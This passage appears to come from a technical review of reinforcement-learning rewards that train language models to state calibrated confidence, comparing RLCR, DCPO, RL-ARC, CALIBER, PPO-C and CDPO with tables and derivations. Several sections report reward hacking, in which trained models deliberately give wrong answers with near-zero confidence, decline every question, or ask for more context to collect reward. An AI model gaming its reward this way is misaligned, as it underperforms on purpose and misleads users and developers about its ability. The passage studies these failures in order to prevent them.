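The paper also adds a condition on effort, because the doubled Brier score shows that honesty about confidence is not enough. When a model states its true probability c, a small gain in ability changes its expected reward at the rate f(c) − g(c), the difference between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer at that confidence. To keep gains in ability from lowering the expected reward, a correct answer must never earn less than a wrong answer given with the same confidence. Because f rises with confidence and g falls, this only needs checking at the lowest confidence.

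RLCR passes, with h = −2 throughout and rewards of 0 for both correct and wrong answers at zero confidence. The doubled Brier score fails. At 10% confidence it gives −0.62 for a correct answer and −0.02 for a wrong one, so a model that has stated 10% gets a higher reward for being wrong. The ordinary 1-or-0 reward, with h = 0, passes in a weak sense because it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly, but also no reason to state any particular confidence. Tan and colleagues also prove that every safe reward can be built by averaging abstention credit over a range of confidence thresholds and, if necessary, adding a constant bonus for correct answers.

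Damani and colleagues reach a matching result for rewards that add a fixed bonus λ for correctness. The bonus must be at least as large as the most by which the penalty for a correct answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same confidence q. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2q, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For log loss, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no bonus is large enough. Setting a minimum stated confidence removes the problem. Tan and colleagues had a minimum of about 0.5%, so they could use log loss safely by giving it a weight of 0.19.

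### Hacking in practice

To test whether models exploit these incentives, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward on four datasets and split most of the results by difficulty. They used GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The table gives accuracy after training on their modified HotpotQA, which omits two source paragraphs at random, and on parts of two mathematics datasets.

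| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-or-0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 32.3% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 31.2% |
| Correctness minus two Brier scores | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log loss | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 40.6% | 31.4% |
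| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier score as the reward, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy HotpotQA questions and 54% on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern because a wrong answer is most advantageous on hard questions. Log loss, which has a higher break-even point, reduced accuracy more. On DeepMath, both rewards reduced accuracy to zero at every difficulty level.

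But an incentive to hack the reward doesn't always lead to hacking. On BigMath, the doubled Brier score left accuracy almost unchanged, even on hard questions that the model answered correctly only a third of the time. Damani and colleagues also found no collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on their HotpotQA data with log loss in place of the Brier score; accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. They found a collapse in an artificial task, where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and could either predict the next draw or decline by answering −1 with zero confidence. The model trained with log loss declined on nearly every question, while the RLCR model predicted the next draw correctly 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

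The collapsed model's ECE and Brier score were both 0, so these measures cannot reveal the failure. Overall accuracy may not reveal it either because, as Tan and colleagues point out, it can keep rising during training while the model abandons some hard questions.

### Rewards that lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence

Many rewards satisfy the conditions, but they differ in how they penalize inaccurate confidence. RLCR penalizes overstating and understating a probability equally. Tan and colleagues arrange a family of safe rewards on a scale, from the 1-or-0 reward, which does not penalize overconfidence, to the Brier-log hybrid, which gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence.

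Suppose the true probability is 70%. The expected loss from being 20 points off, calculated from their formulas, is:

| Reward | Stating 50% | Stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

Under all three rewards, 70% is still the best confidence to state. But a model that can't judge its chances exactly will lose less by erring in the direction the reward penalizes less. Consistent with this, moving toward the hybrid end of the scale generally reduced overconfidence in trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B models. Qwen3-4B on DeepMath was an exception, which the researchers attribute to frequent formatting errors. A developer who considers overconfidence the worse mistake can thus choose a reward that discourages it more strongly.

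That choice can reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, the Brier-log hybrid lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy questions and from 39.4% to 22.6% on medium ones, although the reward satisfies every condition. On the other three datasets, the model's accuracy stayed within three points of its accuracy with the 1-or-0 reward.

The size of the incentive may explain the drop. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, a small increase in that probability raises the expected reward by 1 point per unit of probability under the 1-or-0 reward, 0.6 under RLCR and about 0.36 under the hybrid. The conditions guarantee that this rate is never negative, but it may still be too small for training to make progress on hard questions.

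### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained with RLCR from the same starting model as in their 1-or-0 run, Qwen2.5-7B, and on the same modified HotpotQA, with 20,000 training questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the paragraphs needed to answer it in a third of cases, one in another third, and neither in the rest. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. The researchers used GRPO with 32 responses per question, no KL anchor, and no division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec found could make a model overconfident even under a proper scoring rule. RLCR's results therefore depend on a change to the algorithm as well as on the reward.

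They compared RLCR with the untrained model and with a model trained on the 1-or-0 reward. They also trained a second 7B model as a classifier to predict whether the 1-or-0 model's answers were correct.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six others | AUROC on six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
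| 1-or-0 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1-or-0 reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while losing less than one point of accuracy. Its confidence also carried some information about individual answers, though not a great deal. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, but its Brier score would be 0.235, which is worse than RLCR's 0.21.

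The strongest evidence for this view comes from the six other datasets, where RLCR roughly halved the base model's calibration error (ECE), whereas the 1-or-0 reward increased it. The classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on the other datasets. Even so, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 means that its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

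An overconfident model can also look well calibrated on average if its accuracy happens to be high. On CommonsenseQA, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the 1-or-0 model looked well calibrated even though it stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything.

Prompting the model to examine its own uncertainty accounts for only part of the improvement. The same analysis prompt lowered the 1-or-0 model's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When told to skip the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09, and its responses averaged 113 tokens instead of 249.

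RLCR's advantage was smaller on mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.10 across three test sets, while the model trained with the 1-or-0 reward had an accuracy of 72.9% and an ECE of 0.26. The classifier matched RLCR's ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.67). On five datasets outside mathematics, RLCR's ECE was 0.25 and the 1-or-0 model's was 0.49, but RLCR's accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

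Before RLCR, a short supervised phase trained the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Adding this phase raised AUROC on the mathematics tests to 0.78 but cut accuracy outside mathematics to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against arbitrary numbers brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

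The method also worked on other 7B and 8B models, though its effect varied. On HotpotQA, it reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Both models' accuracy was within a point of what they reached with the 1-or-0 reward.

In their conference abstract, Damani and colleagues describe these results as "no loss in accuracy", which is close to true of their own experiments. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) reports a larger accuracy loss on Llama-3.2-3B and attributes it to deliberately wrong answers given with low confidence, although the RLCR reward never favors such answers.

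### RL-ARC: a second confidence for the reasoning

RLCR's remaining overconfidence on unfamiliar tasks is the target of a 2026 extension. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two confidences, a for its answer and r for the reasoning behind it. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

- 0.4(a − r)² if the answer is correct
- 0.15r² if the answer is wrong

A correct answer earns the full reward only if the model is also confident in its reasoning, and a wrong answer costs more if the model vouched for the steps that led to it. Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six datasets of other kinds:

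| Model | Accuracy: 1-or-0 | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: RL-ARC | ECE: 1-or-0 | ECE: RLCR | ECE: RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 40.5% | 42.1% | 43.3% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

RL-ARC's gains over RLCR are consistent but modest. On Qwen2.5-7B, both methods' confidences barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 on these datasets. When Lee and Lee randomly shuffled RL-ARC's confidences among its answers, ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly below RLCR's 0.20. Most of the improvement over the 1-or-0 model therefore came from lower confidence overall. On Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC separated correct from incorrect answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.66 on the same datasets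 and 0.83 against 0.76 on mathematics.

The extra penalty also breaks the Brier score's guarantee that reporting the true probability maximizes expected reward. A model that chooses both numbers to maximize its expected reward would report an answer confidence slightly below the true probability, at about 67% for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct. This calculation is not in the paper. Lowering confidence slightly would help a model that is still overconfident on new tasks but hurt one that is already well calibrated.

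### The checker must not read the confidence

All of these derivations treat p as fixed while the model chooses q. That is reasonable when a program checks only the extracted answer against a key, as in the HotpotQA and mathematics experiments. If the checker's input also includes the confidence, and the checker tends to approve assertive responses, raising q raises the chance of approval. The best q is then no longer the true probability, and a proper scoring rule can reward overconfidence.

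A scoring rule trains the model to state the probability that the checker will accept its answer, so systematic mistakes in checking become mistakes in confidence. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Damani and colleagues found that noisy checking of mathematics answers could also make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers.

An ordinary reward model does not meet the requirement if its input includes the confidence rating. PPO-C keeps the rating out of that input, but the reward model still scores the answer's quality, while a scoring rule requires a judgment of whether the answer is correct.

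## The case for training the answer and the confidence separately

RLCR gives each response one reward, which GRPO turns into one advantage and applies to every token. The stated confidence therefore affects whether training reinforces or discourages the reasoning that came before it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times, stating 95% confidence three times and 30% once. The RLCR rewards are about 1.00 for the first three responses and 0.51 for the last, which is 0.37 below the group's mean. Training then lowers the probability of everything in the last response, including its correct reasoning.

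Separate rewards would avoid this. All four answers are equally correct, so the reasoning would have an advantage of zero, and training would discourage only the "30%". Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in an overconfident model, the changes that improve accuracy and those that improve calibration point in opposite directions, so a reward that mixes the two goals puts them in conflict.

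### The gradient-conflict argument

The argument defines a model's confidence on a question as an average over all the responses it might give:

c = Σ π(y) φ(y),

where π(y) is the probability of response y and φ(y) is the confidence attached to it, between 0 and 1. Accuracy, a, is the same kind of average with φ(y) replaced by R(y), which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Ma and colleagues make two assumptions: the model is overconfident, so c is greater than a, and φ and R are positively correlated, so correct responses tend to carry higher confidence.

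Training changes both averages by shifting probability from some responses to others. Shifting it toward correct responses raises accuracy, but it also raises average confidence, which is already too high. To express this as a formula, Ma and colleagues take the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when the two directions of change oppose each other. With ℓ as the calibration loss, it equals

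−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ).

Both factors are positive in an overconfident model, so the product is negative. (The equality is exact only if the model can adjust the probability of each response freely.)

An example in the reverse direction shows how this could reduce accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, with 90% confidence when it is right and 80% when it is wrong, its average confidence is 85%. Lowering that average to 84% just by shifting probability toward the less confident responses would cut accuracy from 50% to 40%.

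But that shift would also make calibration worse, because the gap between confidence and accuracy would grow from 35 to 44 points. The proof misses this because it differentiates the calibration loss with accuracy held fixed, even though training changes accuracy too. If accuracy can move and the loss is squared error, the inner product becomes

−2(c − a) × (Cov(R, φ) − Var(R)).

The paper does not include this correction. Since φ lies between 0 and 1, the covariance cannot exceed the variance of R. The inner product is therefore never negative in an overconfident model, and the conflict disappears.

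The assumption that accuracy stays fixed is more realistic when the confidence target is the group's accuracy, which the algorithm computes from the samples and then treats as a constant. RLCR instead compares the model's confidence with whether each individual answer is correct. When confidence is above 50%, the Brier penalty is larger for a wrong answer than for a correct one, so the penalty itself pushes the model toward correct answers. Below 50%, the penalty favors wrong answers, but the one-point reward for a correct answer outweighs this effect.

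The argument also treats each response as a unit. A model that writes its confidence after its answer can lower that confidence without changing the answer, and DCPO exploits this.

### How DCPO works

DCPO stands for decoupled calibration policy optimization. It changes GRPO as follows:

1. The model reasons, gives its answer, and then writes a marker followed by a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. The reasoning and answer earn the usual 1-or-0 reward.
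3. The confidence earns minus the absolute difference between the stated number and a target.
4. The algorithm normalizes each reward separately within the group of eight responses. A mask then applies each advantage only to its own tokens.

The confidence target is the average of the answer's own result and the group's accuracy. If six of eight answers are correct, the target is 0.875 for a correct answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group's accuracy is a steadier signal than a single result, but it is the same for all eight answers, so it doesn't distinguish the correct ones from the wrong ones. ECE was 0.209 with the group's accuracy alone as the target, 0.138 with the answer's own result alone, and 0.128 with the average of the two.

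Ma and colleagues prove that separately trained confidence converges to the true accuracy, but their proof assumes a proper scoring rule. Absolute error, which *CATTO* also uses, is not a proper scoring rule, because it rewards stating the median target. In the example, a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones scores best by stating 0.875, although its chance of being right is 0.75.

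Masking also doesn't completely separate training the answer from training the confidence. The same network weights produce both, so an update meant for one can still change the other.

### DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mostly in accuracy

Ma and colleagues trained several models with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO. The table averages their results over five mathematics benchmarks or three coding benchmarks.

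| Model and task | Accuracy: GRPO | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: DCPO | ECE: GRPO | ECE: RLCR | ECE: DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.372 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% | 0.287 | 0.186 | 0.175 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 0.217 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% | 0.550 | 0.334 | 0.315 |

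The paper's headline result is that DCPO reduced average ECE on mathematics to 0.128, from 0.435 for the untrained Qwen3-8B. RLCR achieved nearly all of that improvement. DCPO's clearer advantage is in accuracy, where it beat RLCR by 4.3 points. It was also 3.2 points more accurate than CCGSPG, which adjusts the GRPO objective according to token confidence and had a much higher ECE of 0.230.

The 4.3-point lead over RLCR is less certain than it looks, because about 2.6 of those points come from AIME24 and AIME25, which have only 30 problems each. The comparison with GRPO also depends on the prompt. The GRPO model solved 60.4% of problems when it only had to answer them, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, which it had not been trained to do. RLCR was less than a point behind GRPO with that second prompt.

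Separation may not account for the whole lead either. The version of DCPO that uses only each answer's own result, as RLCR does, reached 58.7% accuracy with an ECE of 0.138. Its accuracy was 2.2 points higher than RLCR's, but its calibration was barely better. The other 2.1 points of DCPO's accuracy lead came from blending the target, which should affect the answers only through the shared weights.

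When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. RLCR also uses a single reward, but its ECE was 0.139, so mixing the rewards cannot alone explain an ECE of 0.258. The absolute-error term may have made this particular mixture work poorly.

### A conflict at the end of training or on the way there?

Damani and colleagues proved that there is no conflict at RLCR's optimum, but accuracy could still fall in practice. Their theorem describes the end point of training, whereas Ma and colleagues' argument concerns a single training step for a model that is still overconfident. A combined reward could have the right end point but approach it slowly, for instance because RLCR rewards improvement on hard questions less than a 1-or-0 verifier does.

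Ma and colleagues found that the gradient's size fluctuated more under RLCR than under DCPO. But it also fluctuated under the version of DCPO that uses only individual results, so the noise seems to come from the target rather than from mixing the rewards. They compared the mathematics models after about 120 steps, so we can't tell from this comparison whether RLCR learns more slowly or reaches a lower maximum performance.

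Other groups have since compared single and separate rewards:

- Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, repeated the comparison of RLCR and DCPO on Qwen3-8B with three random seeds.
- Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained a model to state its confidence before it answers, with the group's accuracy as the target. They applied the two rewards either to the whole response or each to its own tokens.
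- Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, compared RLCR with a separate Brier reward for the confidence.

| Experiment | Accuracy: single | Accuracy: separate | ECE: single | ECE: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 55.3% | 57.6% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
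| Li and colleagues, mathematics | 52.8% | 49.9% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, code (not trained on) | 77.4% | 77.5% | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Li and colleagues, factual questions (not trained on) | 29.2% | 29.0% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Pavlenko and colleagues, MATH-500, 7B base model | 75.0% | 75.1% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Pavlenko and colleagues, MATH-500, 3B model | 68.7% | 67.9% | 0.06 | 0.03 |

These results don't support the claim that a single reward necessarily lowers accuracy. Fan and colleagues confirmed DCPO's advantage in accuracy but found that it was worse calibrated than RLCR, and on mathematics its ECE was no better than plain GRPO's. Li and colleagues ran the best-controlled test, varying only how rewards were assigned to tokens. The single reward gave better accuracy and calibration in the training domain, while separate rewards gave better calibration in other domains.

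Even with separate rewards, the answer and the confidence need to be trained together. When Li and colleagues trained for accuracy first and then for confidence alone, responses became very short. When asked to find x from two parallel vectors, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and asked for more context. This is confidence reward hacking again, so the answer needs its own reward throughout training.

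### What a confidence report should be compared with

Pavlenko and colleagues' blockwise advantage estimation addresses a problem that separation creates. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, which works for answers because they all start from the same question. But confidence reports follow different answers, some right and some wrong, so the group's mean is a poor baseline for them.

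Suppose a model gives six correct answers and one wrong answer with 90% confidence each, and a second wrong answer with 60% confidence. The 60% report earns a Brier reward of −0.36, below the mean of −0.15 for all eight answers, so training discourages it. But 60% is a better report for a wrong answer than 90%. Pavlenko and colleagues compare confidence reports for wrong answers only with each other, and do the same for correct answers. The mean for the two wrong answers is −0.585, so training with this method encourages the 60% report.

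On the 3B model, this change raised accuracy from 66.4% to 67.9% and lowered ECE from 0.069 to 0.030. The change needs enough right and wrong answers in each group to give a stable mean. Pavlenko and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question.

Separation also widens the choice of scoring rules. Tan and colleagues showed that log loss in a single reward can reward a model for giving deliberately wrong answers. Pavlenko and colleagues often saw the model do this by refusing to answer and stating very low confidence. When they applied log loss only to the confidence tokens, the 7B model reached 76.7% accuracy on MATH-500 with an ECE of 0.03. It needed 1,024 training steps, and after 512 its accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 75.1% for a separate Brier reward. This is better evidence for separation than the accuracy comparisons with RLCR, because it shows that separation prevents a failure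 that a single reward often causes.

Fan and colleagues take separation further with their method, CREDO. The model's confidence is the probability of one reserved token relative to a second, rather than a number it writes. Because the network outputs this value directly, the researchers can train it by regression on squared error instead of rewarding sampled numbers. For models trained on code and tested on mathematics, ECE was 0.12 with CREDO, 0.17 with RLCR and 0.21 with DCPO.

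CREDO only partly separates answer training from confidence training, because it gives more weight to answers whose results differ most from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes. In a run with one seed, removing this weighting cut mathematics accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1%, and removing the model's written analysis of its uncertainty cut it to 70.9%. Learning about confidence apparently helped the model answer better, which is hard to reconcile with a general conflict between the two goals.

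### Single objectives that keep most of the accuracy

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that the choice of target for training confidence matters more than earlier methods assumed. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the question, so its confidence should be trained against the group's accuracy. After answering, it can judge the particular answer, so its confidence should be trained against whether that answer is correct. DCPO blends the two targets into one number, whereas CALIBER has the model state a confidence at each point and trains each against its own target.

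None of the methods that Finlay and colleagues tested sends separate rewards to separate tokens. On held-out mathematics questions, their 7B model scored 78.9% with a correctness reward alone, 78.6% with RLCR, 78.9% with a version of DCPO that used the blended target but a single reward, and 78.0% with CALIBER. ECE was 0.211 with the correctness reward, 0.092 with RLCR, 0.059 with the DCPO version and 0.028 with CALIBER. On a 30B model, calibration training lowered accuracy on these questions by at most 1.6 points.

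Swapping CALIBER's two targets raised the 30B model's ECE from 0.022 to 0.087 on mathematics and from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On the 7B model, the swap made little difference on mathematics but increased ECE on all three datasets from other domains.

Two of the results favor separation. The 30B model scored 42.8% on GPQA when trained with RLCR and 59.9% when trained with the correctness reward, so a single reward for answer and confidence can greatly reduce accuracy outside the training domain. Finlay and colleagues also had trouble training both confidences from the start. The reward for the early confidence varied little within a group, so the other rewards outweighed it. They had to train the early confidence alone first, for 400 of the 500 steps on the 7B model. Normalizing each reward separately, as DCPO does, might make this unnecessary, but they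 leave that combination to future work.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) also use one objective, but for token confidence, in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*. They show that GRPO's gradient, without the division by the standard deviation, gives equal weight to every pair of one correct and one wrong response, however confident the model is in each. Their method, CAPO, gives more weight to pairs in which the wrong response has the higher average token log-probability. It also ignores correct responses that have very low probability under the starting model, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses that have very high probability under it, which may be nearly right.

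On AIME 2025, CAPO raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 0.54 with GRPO to 0.79, with accuracy similar to or better than GRPO's. Both figures average the AUROC within each question. Because AUROC doesn't measure the overall level of confidence, this result doesn't show that one objective can correct a model whose confidence is too high overall. Wang and colleagues did not compare CAPO with RLCR or DCPO.

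### When the answer token is also the confidence

Confidence is harder to separate from the answer when both come from the same token. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study from Amazon Web Services (AWS), examines this case. The model reasons and then writes its choice as a single token, such as "A" or "Safe", and the probability of that token is the model's confidence.

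The researchers sampled 64 responses per question from three untrained Qwen3 models. Between 95% and nearly 100% of the responses gave the final choice a probability above 0.99. An algorithm that can only reinforce sampled responses therefore has almost no examples of moderate confidence to learn from.

They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice. The model switched to the new choice in at least 92% of cases, again giving it a probability close to 1. The final token seems to record the conclusion of the reasoning and carry little information about whether that conclusion is right.

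Their fix excludes the final token from the GRPO reward and trains it with a separate loss. This loss pushes the token's probability toward 1 when the choice is correct, and pushes the probabilities of all the options toward equality when the choice is wrong. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 14.8% with GRPO to 10.6% with the fix, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.4%. ECE fell for all three models on all four datasets, and accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points.

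The target for wrong choices still leaves some overconfidence. With two options and a 70% chance of being right, the loss is lowest when the model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the model cannot distinguish its wrong choices from its right ones.

### Would separation work with a reward model?

If the case for separate training is right, the method should carry over to preference training, because it determines which tokens each reward affects, wherever the reward comes from. A reward model could score the answer without its confidence rating. The algorithm could then apply that score to the answer's tokens and a calibration reward to the confidence tokens. PPO can assign rewards by token, but DPO would need a larger change because its loss compares whole responses.

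PPO-C already goes partway, because it hides the rating from the reward model, but it still gives the whole response a single reward.

No published experiment appears to have fully separated answer training from confidence training while using a reward model. Fan and colleagues call open-ended tasks with graded reward models a natural next step, and Li and colleagues list preference feedback as future work. Pavlenko and colleagues also defer work on rewards that a program cannot verify.

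Even if separation carries over, it would solve only part of the problem. The confidence tokens would still need a training target, and every method in this section that trains stated confidence gets that target from checked answers. Separation would stop a reward model from directly rewarding a high confidence rating, but assertive wording in the answer would still earn a higher score.

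## Do preference-side corrections work when a verifier gives the reward?

PPO-M and activation editing both correct a reward model's bias toward confident wording. A verifier that checks only the answer doesn't have this bias, so neither method has anything to correct. The overconfidence remains because, as Fan and colleagues note, a correctness-only reward does nothing to discourage confident errors.

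A developer could still retrain a reward model with the PPO-M loss, using responses that a verifier has marked right or wrong. If the reward model fits those labels, it provides a calibrated estimate of the probability that a response is correct. But, as with preference labels, a language model trained to maximize the score would state high confidence whenever that estimate is above 50%, instead of reporting the estimate itself. Showing users the reward model's estimate directly would be simpler, much as with the classifier that Damani and colleagues compared with RLCR.

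PPO-C and CDPO are better candidates for transfer. PPO-C can use the verifier's 1 or 0 in place of a reward model's score, and CDPO can use the verifier's verdicts as labels. The calculations below, which are not in Leng and colleagues' paper, assume that the model knows its chance of being correct and that training runs until the reward or loss stops improving.

### PPO-C with a 1-or-0 reward

Let p be the chance that an answer is correct and s the stated confidence. The running mean of past rewards, a, is now the model's recent average accuracy. With Leng and colleagues' weight of w = 2, the expected reward is

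p + 2(p − a)(s − 0.5) = a + 2s(p − a).

This expected reward is a straight line in s, so the best confidence is 100% when p is above a and 0% when p is below a. With an average accuracy of 60%, the best confidence is 100% for a model with a 70% chance of being right and 0% for a model with a 50% chance. The table compares the expected rewards under PPO-C and RLCR at that average accuracy.

| Chance of being correct | PPO-C: state 0% | PPO-C: state the true chance | PPO-C: state 100% | RLCR: state 0% | RLCR: state the true chance | RLCR: state 100% |
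|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.74 | **0.80** | 0.00 | **0.49** | 0.40 |
| 50% | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 | **0.25** | 0.00 |
| 30% | **0.60** | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.09** | −0.40 |

The RLCR and PPO-C rewards are more similar than they look in the table. If r is the verifier's 1 or 0, the RLCR reward simplifies to 2rs − s², and the PPO-C reward simplifies to 2rs − 2as + a. Both reward confidence in a correct answer equally, through the term 2rs, but they differ in how they penalize confidence whether or not the answer is correct. PPO-C's penalty grows at a constant rate set by average accuracy over all questions, so if a little confidence raises the expected reward, full confidence raises it most. RLCR's penalty grows faster as s rises, so the expected reward is highest at s = p. Under the conditions that Tan and colleagues derived, PPO-C's slopes balance correctly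 only at s = a.

Accuracy also suffers under PPO-C. When the chance p of a correct answer is below the average accuracy a, the highest expected reward is a, whatever the value of p. Raising p from 10% to 40% adds 0.30 to the expected reward under a plain verifier and 0.15 under RLCR, but nothing under PPO-C if average accuracy is 60% and the model states the confidence that maximizes its reward, 0%. Above the average, each gain in accuracy adds twice as much expected reward as under a plain verifier, so PPO-C shifts the incentive from hard questions to easy ones. The loss of incentive on hard questions would be gradual. At the same stated confidence s, a correct answer receives 2s more reward than a wrong one, so a model that still states 90% on hard questions has a strong incentive to improve, which weakens as its confidence falls.

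A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence also earns a reward of *a*. On a hard question, this ties with an honest attempt, so PPO-C neither rewards nor discourages this kind of confidence reward hacking. Even a small penalty on response length would then make the deliberately wrong answer the better choice. The running mean offers some protection, because a fall in overall accuracy lowers *a* and puts more questions above the threshold.

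Changing the weight w helps only partly. At zero confidence, a correct answer earns 1 − w/2 more than a wrong one, so Leng and colleagues' setting of 2 is the largest weight that does not favor deliberate errors under a verifier. Setting w to 0.5 keeps three-quarters of the usual incentive to improve on hard questions, but expected reward is still highest at a confidence of 0% or 100%.

Replacing the running mean with the average for the same question, as GRPO does when it calculates advantages, would only move the threshold. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, the correction would then favor 100% confidence in an answer with a 40% chance of being correct.

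In practice, a trained model might never reach these extremes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that on-policy training learns only from confidence values that the model itself samples. An overconfident model would seldom sample 0%, which would slow the damage but also slow any correction of overconfidence on hard questions. RLCR has the same limitation.

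### High and low labels from a verifier

If a verifier supplies CDPO's labels, the high-confidence copy of a response wins when the answer is correct, and the low-confidence copy wins when it is wrong. This removes one weakness of the original method, because p is now the chance that the answer is correct rather than the chance that a judge prefers it.

The weakness in the level of confidence remains. Take the confidence terms alone, and suppose that the model starts out equally likely to say "high" and "low". The loss is lowest when the odds of saying "high" are

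(p / (1 − p))^(1/β),

where β is DPO's scaling coefficient. PPO-M with a KL penalty gave the same expression. The table shows how often the model would say "high".

| Chance of being correct | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98% | 60% | 52% | 51% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 98% | 69% | 60% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 84% | 70% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

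At β = 0.1, a model that is right 60% of the time would output "high" confidence 98% of the time. Leng and colleagues set β to 0.01, where a model that is right only 51% of the time would output "high" almost always. They trained for only one epoch at a low learning rate, so their CDPO models probably stopped far short of that rate.

A β of 1 looks like a solution, since the model then says "high" exactly as often as it is right. There are three problems with it:

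- A user normally sees one response, which says either "high" or "low". If every answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the answers marked "low" are right 70% of the time too.
- The result depends on an even start. If the model begins with odds of nine to one in favor of "high", then at β = 1 it still says "high" 79% of the time on questions where it is right 30% of the time. Most models that need the correction start out overconfident.
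- A larger β holds the whole model closer to its starting point. Applied to the ordinary DPO term as well, it would also limit how much the model learns about giving better answers.

Finer confidence levels don't solve the problem by themselves. Suppose each preference pair compares stated confidences of 100% and 60% for an answer that is correct 60% of the time. Whenever the answer is correct, 100% is the better forecast, so it wins six comparisons in ten and the model learns to prefer it. Under the Brier score, 60% is better because the size of each error counts. Stating 100% instead of 60% lowers the Brier penalty by 0.16 when the answer is correct and raises it by 0.64 when the answer is wrong, so the average penalty is higher. A preference pair records only which confidence won, but weighting each pair by the difference in Brier scores would restore the missing sizes.

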